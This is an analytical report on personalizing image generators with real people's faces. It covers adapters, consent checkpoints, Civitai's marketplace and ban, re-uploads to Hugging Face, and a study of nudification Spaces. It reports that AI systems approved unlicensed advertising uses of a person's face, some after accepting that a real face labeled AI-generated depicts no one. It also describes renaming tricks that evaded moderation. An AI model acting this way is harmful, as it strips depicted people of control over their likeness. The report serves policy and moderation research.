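# How image generators should handle requests to personalize on a real person's likeness

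## How an image generator is adapted to one person, and where a check can sit

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These models are now ordinary consumer software. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). On its own, such a model can draw a woman on a beach, but it can't draw a particular woman unless she is so famous that its training material contained many captioned photos of her.

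Personalization removes that limit. It makes a generator depict one specific person, either by training it further on photos of them or by supplying photos with the request. The result reproduces the person's likeness, the features (mainly face, body and voice) by which others can recognize them. People use this for profile portraits and birthday cards. They also use it to put strangers into advertisements and to make intimate images without consent, which are realistic pictures of an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. The technique is the same in every case, so the companies that make and host these systems have to decide whose permission to ask for and when to ask, and the options for when depend on how the technique works.

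### How a text-to-image model works

Many image generators are diffusion models or closely related models. Developers take a very large collection of captioned images, add random noise to each, and train a neural network to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a clean image is left.

In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) read the public code of FLUX.1, a downloadable model that the company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, to work out how it operates. FLUX.1 uses a variant called rectified flow. Training blends a picture with noise in some proportion t, giving (1 − t) × noise + t × picture, and the network learns to predict the difference, picture − noise. This difference gives the direction that generation follows in small steps from noise to picture. Training and generation both work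 on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end of generation.

Text encoders, which are neural networks, convert the prompt's words into lists of numbers. At every step, the model relates those numbers to each patch of the emerging picture, which is how the word "beach" produces sand and water.

Words are a poor way to specify a face. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a very detailed description fits many different-looking subjects. To generate one particular person, a user has to get information from photos into the system, and there are three main ways to do that.

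### Three routes to a person's likeness

The oldest method is further training, which two papers introduced in August 2022. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged. It searches for a new "word", a list of numbers in the format the text encoder uses for ordinary words, that makes the model reproduce three to five photos of an object. A user can then put this word in any sentence. Ruiz and colleagues introduced DreamBooth, which trains the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it draws) on three to five photos and ties the subject to a rare identifier that then serves as its name. In a comparison of the results, 72 people preferred DreamBooth for faithfulness to the subject in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%.

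Neither method was built around strangers' faces. The DreamBooth test set consisted of 21 objects and 9 pets, with no people, but nothing in the method limits it to such subjects.

Retraining a whole model is clumsy, because the result is another model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already found a way around this for language models, and users of image models took it up. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and its product is an adapter: a small file of extra weights that a user adds to a base model. A neural network stores its weights in large grids, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains only a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices:

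W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. (In practice a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA.) The adapter therefore holds r × (d + k) numbers, compared with d × k for a full correction. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also describes this saving. FLUX.1 works with lists of 3072 numbers, and a 3072 by 3072 matrix has 9,437,184 weights. A rank-16 adapter to it has 3072 × 16 = 49,152 weights in each of B and A, for a total of 98,304, or about 1% of the weights in the full matrix.

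The reason so few parameters are enough is partly empirical. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple change to each matrix, and in their tests on the language model GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough.

The small size matters for consent because a person's likeness becomes a file that anyone can upload, download and combine with a base model they already have. In the GPT-3 example, a customized version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that adapters made up 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai.

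An adapter file is hard to recall once people have downloaded it. A site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's disks, and the developer of the base model has nothing to withdraw because the base model never changed. A user can also merge the adapter into the base and save the merged weights W' as a standalone model, which leaves no separate adapter file to look for.

Reference-image editing, the third route, needs no training for the individual person. The user supplies a photo with the request, and the model alters it or reuses the face. *DVI* (2025) describes how early systems gave the generator a general summary of the photo, which lost the fine detail of faces, and how later ones used face recognition networks to capture identity better. *PSTF-AttControl* (2025) shows that one photo can be enough. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler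 approach. It converts the photo into the same kind of units as the image being generated and places both in one sequence, so that information from the photo is available throughout the process. Generating a 1024 by 1024 pixel image this way takes three to five seconds.

*Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports that further training has tended to preserve identity better but take more time and computing. That advantage in preserving identity may not last long, because large consumer services compete on it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised better preservation of the subjects in reference photos.

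Google's Gemini users no longer have to upload photos of themselves. In June 2026 Sharon (2026), a product manager for the Gemini app, announced that Gemini can fetch images of the user from Google Photos, with the user's permission, and that eligible people in the United States get this feature free. Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana* (2026) reported, when the feature first appeared for paying subscribers, that it can also use labeled photos of the user's "loved ones". The account holder gives the permission, and the loved ones may not know about it.

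### Five points where a check can sit

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) places controls over consent at three stages: training, inference (running the model on a request) and dissemination. For personalization, it helps to have five checkpoints, with inference split into separate checks on the photo, the wording of the request and the finished picture, because each offers different evidence.

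| Checkpoint | What a check can examine | Who controls it on a hosted service | Who controls it on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The photos, and any proof that the person agreed | The service | The user; no upload takes place |
| Training | Whether to make an adapter of this person | The service that runs the training | The user |
| Prompt | The wording, together with the photo or adapter | The service | The user, who can remove any filter |
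| Output | The finished image, before anyone receives it | The service | The user, who can remove any filter |
| Distribution | The adapter or image that someone wants to publish | The service, for its own sharing features; elsewhere, the site that receives the file | The site that receives the file |

Upload is the earliest point for a consent check, and the only one before the system has processed the face. A service can ask the user for an attestation, which is a statement, usually a ticked box, that the depicted person has agreed. It can also ask for stronger evidence, such as having the person appear on camera. A check at training can prevent an adapter from being created, which matters a lot because adapters are hard to recall, but it misses reference-image editing, which involves no training.

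The same prompt can be harmless with a drawing and abusive with a photo of a classmate, so a prompt filter has to consider the words and the image together. A check on the output can catch what the wording concealed. It can detect nudity or match the face against those of people the service protects, but neither result shows whether the person agreed.

On a hosted service, one company usually controls the first four points. By contrast, Hawkins and colleagues write that users can run and modify downloadable models without the developer's oversight, which often makes filters ineffective. The developer's remaining influence comes from what it did before release. Batifol and colleagues, for example, report that they used filtering and adversarial training to keep their model from producing nonconsensual intimate images or sexual images of children. Such measures make abuse harder, but further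 training can change what a model will produce, which is why Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for developers of open models to prevent abuse completely.

Distribution is then the only point at which someone other than the user can still intervene. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites should require evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person. This would make such models harder to find, but it would not affect files that people share privately.

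The table's two columns are pure cases, and many real arrangements mix them. A site may publish an adapter that someone trained at home and also let visitors run it on the site's servers, which gives the site control over the prompt and the output. When one company builds an app on another's hosted model, both can check the request, but each may assume that the other does.

Hutiri and colleagues think the moment of the request has been neglected. They want systems to assume a refusal by default and to compare each request with conditions that the rights holder has set in advance. Their case study concerns music, but the reasoning also applies to faces. A flat block on real people stops even users who have permission, so it produces wrongful refusals, or blocks on requests that the law and the service's own rules allow. A check against recorded conditions can let those users through. It requires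 that someone other than the user runs the model and that the depicted person has recorded conditions, which most people have not done.

### Who is depicted, and what they agreed to

The right check also depends on who is in the photo. The easiest case is the user's own face, because the service only has to establish that the user is the person in the photo. A liveness check helps by testing whether the face in front of the camera is a live person's rather than a photo or recording.

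Requests are harder to check when they involve another adult's likeness. The service has only a photo and the user's word, so it can't distinguish a friend who agreed from a former partner who would never agree. The two cases are morally very different, and only evidence from the depicted person can tell them apart.

A public figure is someone whose public role may justify some depictions without consent, such as satire of a head of government, but not intimate images. The definition varies by law and by service.

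The dead can neither agree nor object. Hutiri and colleagues note that rights in a person's work can lapse after death or pass to others. Where rights in a likeness survive, an heir may permit uses the dead person would have hated. Children lack the capacity to consent. A parent can reasonably agree to a cartoon of the family on holiday, but no one's agreement makes a sexual image of a child acceptable. A single family photo can include several of these people, so one ticked box for the whole upload is too crude a check.

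Where consent is the right test, the person must have adequate information, choose voluntarily and be capable of deciding. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) take these core conditions from medical ethics in *Can AI be Consentful?* European data protection law adds that consent must be specific to a purpose and that the person can withdraw it at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI strains these conditions in three ways. Nobody can foresee all the outputs that their data will make possible (the scope problem). People consent at one moment but the outputs continue indefinitely, so withdrawing consent loses its effect (the temporality problem). And by agreeing, people may enable synthetic versions of themselves that act against their own values, which leaves them with less control over how others see them (the autonomy trap).

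An adapter can exceed the scope of a person's consent. Someone who agrees to a studio portrait has agreed to one picture, but the adapter that produces it can also place that person in a political rally, an advertisement or a bedroom. Pistilli and Trevelin are mainly concerned with withdrawing consent for data already absorbed into a large model, where removal may require retraining. A personal adapter is a separate file, so a service that holds the only copy can delete it and remove what it added. Once the file has left the service, withdrawal depends on whether everyone who holds a copy is willing to delete it.

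Consent can still work if permission is tied to a specific use and checked at each new one. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) tested whether five current AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can apply such permissions to Ren's own face. Each request came with a written license record showing, for example, that Ren had permitted a conference portrait but not a skincare advertisement, or had withdrawn permission. When the instructions stated that only a valid authorization for the stated purpose counts, the systems approved none of the 540 requests that lacked one. Without that rule, they wrote the advertising material for 12 of 75 such requests. The systems produced only decisions and text, not images, and because the test used a single face, the figures show that failures occur but not how often. Still, reading a clear record seems to be the easy part, and the larger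 problem is that most services lack either the record or the rule.

In another part of the test, the rule was in force, no license existed, and a note described the attached portrait of Ren as AI-generated. Several systems approved the advertisement, in 13 of 30 runs with such a portrait. The stated reason was that an AI-generated image shows no real person, although anyone who knew Ren would have recognized the face.

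## Civitai: a marketplace for models of real people

Civitai is an American website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. It opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It hosted tens of thousands of adapters that reproduce real people until it banned them all in May 2025.

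Users made and uploaded these files, so Civitai's main chance to intervene came at distribution, the last of the five checkpoints. By then the adapter already existed, and usually nobody had asked the person it depicted for permission.

### Model pages, on-site generation and bounties

Every model on Civitai has a page where its creator posts the file, a name, descriptive tags and some example pictures. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 232,164 items published by January 2025, 94% of them adapters and 4% standalone models. Visitors can download a file and run it on their own computers. They can also generate pictures on the site, paying in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar.

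Civitai has sometimes used the control that on-site generation gives it. After critical press coverage, it introduced a small add-on to steer models away from drawing children. According to the technology news outlet 404 Media, the site applied the add-on automatically whenever it detected a mature theme in a prompt.

Civitai also lets users commission work from each other through bounties. A user describes what they want, attaches example pictures and offers Buzz for the best entry. Of the 4,847 bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 62% were for adapters, which remain useful long after the bounty ends, and 30% were for finished images.

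When Civitai launched bounties in 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

### Rules for pictures, but not for models

Before 2025, Civitai prohibited images of real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and all photorealistic images of minors. The company also wrote that everyone has the right to their own likeness, and it offered to remove a person's likeness on request.

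Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that this policy covered what visitors could see on the site, such as a model's example pictures, but did not require consent for the model itself. A user could publish an adapter of an actress with a few inoffensive portraits on the page, and anyone could then download it and make whatever images they liked. The offer to remove models on request helped only people who knew that a model of them existed.

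Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes online groups whose members used this gap. They downloaded adapters of real people, combined them with sexual ones on their own computers or rented servers, and posted the results on porn sites and social media. Some of the people pictured were barely known Instagram users.

Civitai could enforce rules against particular kinds of models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. Such a model might escape notice under an innocent name, so the comparison with celebrity adapters is imperfect. But adapters openly named after famous people would have been much easier to find, and Civitai left them up because its rules allowed them.

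In August 2024 Civitai imposed its first real restriction, a ban on bounties (paid requests) for depictions of real people. For the next nine months, users could still publish an adapter of a named actress but could not offer to pay for one.

### Counting the models, the people and the requests

Three research teams measured this market shortly before the ban, mainly using metadata such as the name, tags, date and number of downloads attached to each file, picture or request.

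Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. The models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. Creators chose the tag themselves, so it doesn't establish that the person depicted was a public figure. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

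The finding that 96% of such models target women comes from a smaller set, though Ghosh and colleagues cite it as if it covered all of the nearly 35,000. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and a second host, Hugging Face, for variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged just over 2,000 to be models of real people, and 96% of these depicted women, going by the name. In the larger "Celebrity" set, they checked gender only for the 100 most downloaded models and found a similar imbalance, with 97 depicting women.

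Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month of FLUX's release, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A few people uploaded many of the models. One user uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active accounts, which would be much less work than judging models one by one.

Money seems to have mattered less to the uploaders than one might expect. The "Celebrity" models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents per model. Civitai also offered status, and Wagner and Cetinic point to a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models.

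Wagner and Cetinic analyzed metadata from the whole site, covering 40.6 million images and 231,252 models. They used a different label, the site's "person of interest" flag, and found it on 33,804 adapters, or 15% of the total. This is very close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues, although the two labels may not cover the same files. Both counts miss any model of a real person that nobody had labeled as one.

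Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person and give their country, gender and up to three professions. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. Merging duplicates left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men.

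This method can find only people with a public record. A former partner or a classmate would be excluded at the first step, because the language models would not recognize the name. The list is good evidence that thousands of well-known people had adapters made of them, but it can't show how many private people also had them made.

In the same study, the share of images that Wagner and Cetinic class as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Their threshold appears to be low, since their comparison of women and men counts every rating above the mildest, including images of revealing clothing. Their list of the 30 most downloaded adapters is more telling. One of them, downloaded 363,060 times, had a name that refers directly to nudification, the practice of turning a clothed photo into a nude.

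Ghosh and colleagues studied demand by saving every public bounty posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They used a language model to sort the requests by theme, and a person checked each one that seemed to involve a real individual. They confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes (realistic synthetic media of identifiable people), 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 counted as adult content, based on the site's own ratings of the example pictures.

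That number is probably too low. The language model refused to process very explicit pictures, so for bounties with adult images the team could search only the titles and descriptions for signs of a real person. The team would have missed any request that identified its target only through the attached photos. A deepfake request with explicit wording but harmless pictures would also have been counted as non-sexual.

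On some of these pages, Civitai posted a notice that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were acceptable, with instructions for the depicted person to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual deepfake requests and 58.3% of the adult ones. The difference between these rates is uncertain because there were only 24 adult requests, 14 with the notice and 10 without. The 14 pages with the notice are no more reassuring, because Civitai had recognized that a real person was involved and posted its rule but left the adult requests up.

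### What the metadata cannot show

The three studies show that the supply of models was large, that the targets were overwhelmingly women, and that many were not celebrities in any ordinary sense. The evidence of what people intended to do with the models is weaker. In the "Celebrity" set, 14.5% of models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw". The tag "sexy" does not prove that anyone planned to make an intimate image. The low figures for the explicit tags also prove little, because uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags on a site that banned sexual images of real people.

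Reading the models' names didn't settle what users planned to do with them either. Hawkins and colleagues also classed about 12% of their hand-labeled models of real people as sexual, but usually because the person depicted worked in adult films. Adult performers can object to fabricated sexual images of themselves as much as anyone else can.

Almost nothing is known about what people made at home with these models. One download could have led to thousands of images or none, and those images could have been birthday jokes or intimate pictures. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to run any of the models for ethical reasons, so they could not test how lifelike or sexual the results would be. Maiberg fills part of this gap by reporting on groups that used the files, but those people had gathered to make nonconsensual porn, so their habits can't be generalized to all 15 million downloads.

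The uncertainty matters less for a host's policy because a host has to decide about a file before anyone uses it. In this case, the host knew that the file could produce any scene. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any model description they examined.

### Why Civitai changed its mind

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images that depict real people, with no exception for harmless pictures or public figures. The removal also covered fan art of characters played by famous actors, and the update gave Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones as the example.

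Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and wrote that it had to finish implementing it that week. Events that spring support this explanation. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai had already banned several kinds of fetish content, stopped creators from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor despite these concessions and would stop taking card payments on 23 May. The ban came one day before that date.

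Civitai also cited new laws, especially the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law accounts for the breadth of the ban. Maiberg describes the American law as directed at nonconsensual adult content, which would not include a non-sexual portrait of a film star. Hawkins and colleagues describe the European rules on synthetic media mainly as requirements to make such media identifiable, for instance with watermarks. The laws may well have made payment companies more nervous, and so contributed to the ban more than their wording suggests.

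The influence of the press is harder to judge. 404 Media had reported on abuse of the site since 2023, and Maiberg, who writes for 404 Media, credits both that reporting and the processors for the changes of 2025. But Civitai kept its models of real people through more than a year of this reporting and dropped them within days of losing card payments. Bad publicity may have influenced the processors too, but the one that cut Civitai off remained unnamed, so its reasons are unknown.

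I would therefore put the payment companies first, and a second case points the same way.

In July 2025, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted models of real celebrities and pornographic content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributed that decision to payment processors as well.

Payment companies are powerful enforcers because any website that sells something needs them, and they can act within days. But they mainly want to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and a total ban does that better than a system that distinguishes people who agreed from people who did not. Neither the person in the picture nor a user who had that person's permission has a say in the negotiation.

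Their leverage also has limits. Civitai announced that it later turned Civitai Green, a version of the site without adult content, into a separate service that accepts cards. In April 2026 it moved its full catalog and adult community to civitai.red, which takes only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's advertising page. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* also lists civitai.red as a working part of the service in 2026.

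Civitai's written rule against models of real people did not change, even though a site that runs on cryptocurrency is less vulnerable to pressure from card companies. A copy of the announcement from May 2026, after the split, still states that Civitai no longer permits real-person likeness content. The company still needed card payments for Civitai Green, and the laws it had cited were still in force.

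### What disappeared and what stayed online

A few days after Civitai announced the ban, Maiberg searched for adapters of real people and found that many were gone. Members of a Telegram group for nonconsensual porn complained about the loss. Civitai had promised uploaders that they could still access their own files for a short period. Other users had started copying the collection earlier, when the trouble with the payment processor became public. Their archiving group had more than 100 members, one of whom said that many thousands of models had become inaccessible before anyone could save them. 404 Media reported that over 5,000 of the removed models later reappeared on Hugging Face.

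Paid requests were more persistent. Ghosh and colleagues found that deepfake bounties continued after the August 2024 ban on them, and that both sexual and non-sexual ones were still on the site when they wrote their paper, published in January 2026. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in February 2026 that requests and responses were still available. Some of these may be old pages that Civitai never deleted, which is a lesser failure than accepting new requests. But an old page can still lead visitors to the adapter that won the bounty, so a host that bans a kind of model also needs to remove the requests for it.

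No one has yet repeated the large counts of 2024 for the period after the ban. → 

Ghosh and colleagues offer their own figures as a baseline for anyone who wants to do so.

### Recognizing a face that has no name

Enforcement is easiest when the uploader includes the person's name with the file. A host can search names and tags for known people and compare the example pictures with photos of celebrities. But a ban gives uploaders a strong reason to leave the name off. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could detect models of people who are not well known.

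Face recognition software names a face by searching for it among many known faces, a task called identification. The collection includes film stars but usually not classmates, so a search for a classmate finds nothing. Human moderators have the same problem. In *Facial Recognition*, a proposal posted on Civitai's feedback board when the site still allowed models of real people, a user complained that sexual images of lesser-known people could go undetected. Moderators might even dismiss a correct report because they did not recognize the person.

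The user proposed that creators supply photos from their training data so that the site could recognize the same face in sexual images. The proposal would also have let people register an objection to any use of their likeness. About two years after the user submitted it, it was still marked "Awaiting Dev Review". It might have worked while creators could publish such models openly, but under a total ban, a creator who supplied the photos would be admitting to a violation.

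Adding more faces to the collection would help, but it would also produce more errors. Suppose a host stores one photo of each of the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified, and its software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons (its false match rate). An invented face would have about a 0.8% chance of matching someone in the collection (8,243 divided by a million). If the host screened 100,000 adapters of invented faces, it would wrongly flag about 800 of them. Doubling the collection would roughly double the false alarms. Storing the faces of private people would also create a sensitive database of people who, for the most part, never asked to be in it.

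A host can run an adapter with neutral prompts and see whether the same face keeps appearing. That test could reveal an adapter built around one face, whatever the adapter's name, but not whether the face belongs to a living person, because creators also train adapters on invented characters.

### What lawful users lost, and the case for letting them back

The ban covered much harmless or plainly consensual content, including fan art of film characters and decent portraits of public figures. The announcement contained no exception for people who wanted to publish a model of their own face, or for professional models who had agreed to have one published.

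It is hard to say how many people this affected. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties, out of 323, in which the requester claimed to want a model of themselves or their spouse. Three said the pictures showed them. The fourth said they showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Any of these claims may be true, but the site had no way to check them. Bounties are also a poor guide to the total, since people who want a model of their own face can train one privately and have little reason to publish it.

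Civitai expected many users to be frustrated and wrote that it had often defended the value of likeness content. Those users have a serious argument that Civitai should have punished the people who made abusive images and left everyone else alone. More than nine in ten of the deepfake requests that Ghosh and colleagues found had no adult example pictures, and the site already prohibited sexual images of real people.

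Civitai couldn't see who made abusive images because people made them elsewhere, with files whose pages looked respectable. Nobody can tell from a non-sexual request for an adapter what pictures the requester will later make with it. A person may also reasonably object to a stranger distributing a tool that puts them in any scene, even if nobody uses it for sexual images.

This reply justifies requiring consent, but it does not justify refusing people who can prove they gave it, and the users are right about that. Civitai seems to have accepted the point in principle, since it announced that it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. In the May 2026 copy of the announcement, this is still a future possibility.

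Such a system could also help protect people the host cannot identify. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, so it needs no database of everyone. A host could require that any lifelike adapter built around a single face match a person who has appeared on camera and agreed to its publication. An adapter of a classmate made without their knowledge would then be refused because no matching person had agreed on camera, even if the host did not know who the classmate was. Much of the burden would fall on creators of lifelike invented characters, who have no one to put in front of the camera. A host would have to give them another way to show where the face came from, or accept that it will wrongly refuse some of them.

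## Hugging Face: open tools and re-uploaded models

Thousands of the adapters that Civitai deleted in May 2025 soon reappeared on Hugging Face, a much larger site where researchers, universities and companies share AI models. In July 2026 the site hosted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

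When someone downloads an adapter and runs it at home, Hugging Face controls only the distribution. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are web pages that run a model using code written by a user. Anyone can use them from a browser, free and without installing anything. In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a photo, types an instruction and gets back an altered picture. Hugging Face typically supplies the computers that do this work, but the Space's author decides whether the code checks the photo, the prompt or the result.

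Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", along with any sexual content involving minors. As 404 Media pointed out, the policy does not explicitly forbid models that reproduce a real person. Civitai's rules had the same gap before 2025.

### How the deleted models came back

In July 2025, 404 Media found over 5,000 of Civitai's deleted models of real people on Hugging Face. The volunteers who had begun archiving Civitai's collection before the ban had uploaded them. By then their Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

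The volunteers gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for the actress's name would not find them. They also ran a separate index website, where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old Civitai address or hash to get sample pictures and a link to the copy. A hash is a long number that software computes from a file's contents, and it is almost always unique to those contents.

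The reporter also used the index to trace the models. Wagner and Cetinic, who had cataloged Civitai before the ban, gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing the deleted models' names, former addresses and hashes. The reporter entered these into the archive site and followed the links.

The 5,000 figure covers only copies found through this index, so the true number may have been higher. 404 Media reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so about a tenth had resurfaced within two months. The count doesn't show how often people downloaded the copies or what they made with them. Most of the copies depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media accepted that people might want those for mockery or criticism.

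Hugging Face could have used the same spreadsheet to find the files by hashing each file it stored and looking for matches. This would find only exact copies, because any change to a file gives it a new hash. Hugging Face would also have had to decide which matching files broke its own rule, which was narrower than Civitai's ban on all models of real people, including harmless ones.

That decision was easy for some files. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published a week after the 404 Media report, described dozens of adapters whose file names made clear that they were for pornographic images of particular celebrities. One produced sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been online for almost five months. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that its team was always working to identify content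 that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, and it did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of them.

A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making nude deepfakes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The purpose was again clear from the file names. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

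A simple search of file names would have found many of the adapters, and suspending a handful of accounts would have stopped much of the uploading. Instead, Hugging Face seems to have removed individual files after journalists pointed to them.

### What AI Forensics measured

Bouchaud and Semenzin studied Spaces, where Hugging Face's position is different because it runs the tools as well as storing them. They measured what the underlying models would do, whether the Spaces had any safeguards, and what visitors asked for.

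On 25 June 2026, they identified the models behind the Spaces ranked highest by default in Hugging Face's image-editing category. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to show that person topless. Seven of the top nine models complied.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) called these the nine most used tools, and other coverage called them the most popular, but the ranking is by "relevance", not use. Testing nine models with one request also can't show what share of all image-editing Spaces would produce a nude. The researchers prompted the models directly, so a Space with its own filter might have refused. The test does show that an ordinary user can get this result from most of the leading models without tricks or technical skill.

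The figure on safeguards comes from a different and larger sample. On the same day, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, check the source code of every Space that outputs images or video for moderation. Only 3% had a check on the finished picture, usually a standard component that detects sexually explicit images and returns an error. The model found no Space that checked the prompt or the uploaded photo. Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to the company, which the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, puts the number of Spaces in this review at nearly 500, so 3% is about 15.

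A review of a Space's code can miss safeguards outside it, such as training that makes the model resist sexual requests or a filter at an outside service that the Space calls. The sample may also include tools that couldn't make an intimate image at all, so a missing filter matters little for them. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and the study reports no manual check of its answers. Even if it missed as many filters as it found, the share with filters would be only 6%.

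To learn what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and spent a week recording what visitors submitted. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used Google's Gemma 4 model to sort the requests by type and checked a subset of the results by hand.

Gemma classed 73% of the requests, or roughly 790, as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 60% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photo, and 95% of those targeted women. About 50 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, targeted a minor. The other 27% of all requests were for everyday edits such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

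The 73% is not necessarily a lower bound for such Spaces, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as another request. A new, unknown Space may also attract people whose requests better-known tools have already blocked. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so nobody can tell whether the sexual requests came from hundreds of people or a few persistent ones. The percentage describes requests to a few Spaces in one week, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all 1.5 million.

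A request also doesn't show whether the person in the photo agreed, or even exists. The researchers say it is unclear how many of the people shown were real rather than AI-generated. They found recognizable individuals in only 3.6% of requests, so a filter that protected a list of celebrities would have let nearly all of them through. A filter that refused to undress anyone in an uploaded photo would not have needed to identify the person.

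### The company's answer and the regulators

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them and incorporated some of the company's feedback. According to Hassan's letter, which cites the magazine WIRED, Hugging Face publicly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. In the same response, the company said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

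The second claim is plausible if taken literally. Each Space runs its author's code, so there may be no single point where Hugging Face can read every prompt and picture. But Hugging Face doesn't need one filter for the whole platform. It could give authors a standard filter, require it in Spaces that edit photos of people, and check the code before such a Space goes public. An outside group with no special access has already reviewed nearly 500 Spaces in roughly this way.

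AI Forensics reported on 5 August, on the project page for its study *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make intimate images without consent. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could use such a test to identify which Spaces need a filter, though the finding doesn't refute what the company said about filtering requests.

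Loupia reported on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police portal for reporting illegal content online. The Commission said the same day that it was examining the findings, and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Hassan asked the company to answer questions by 20 August, including how many such tools it had found and removed. As of early December 2026, no decision by these authorities or reply to Hassan appears to have been made public.

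Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argued that the EU's ban on nudification apps could miss upstream tools on a model host, depending on how the law treats open releases.

### What a host can reasonably be asked to do

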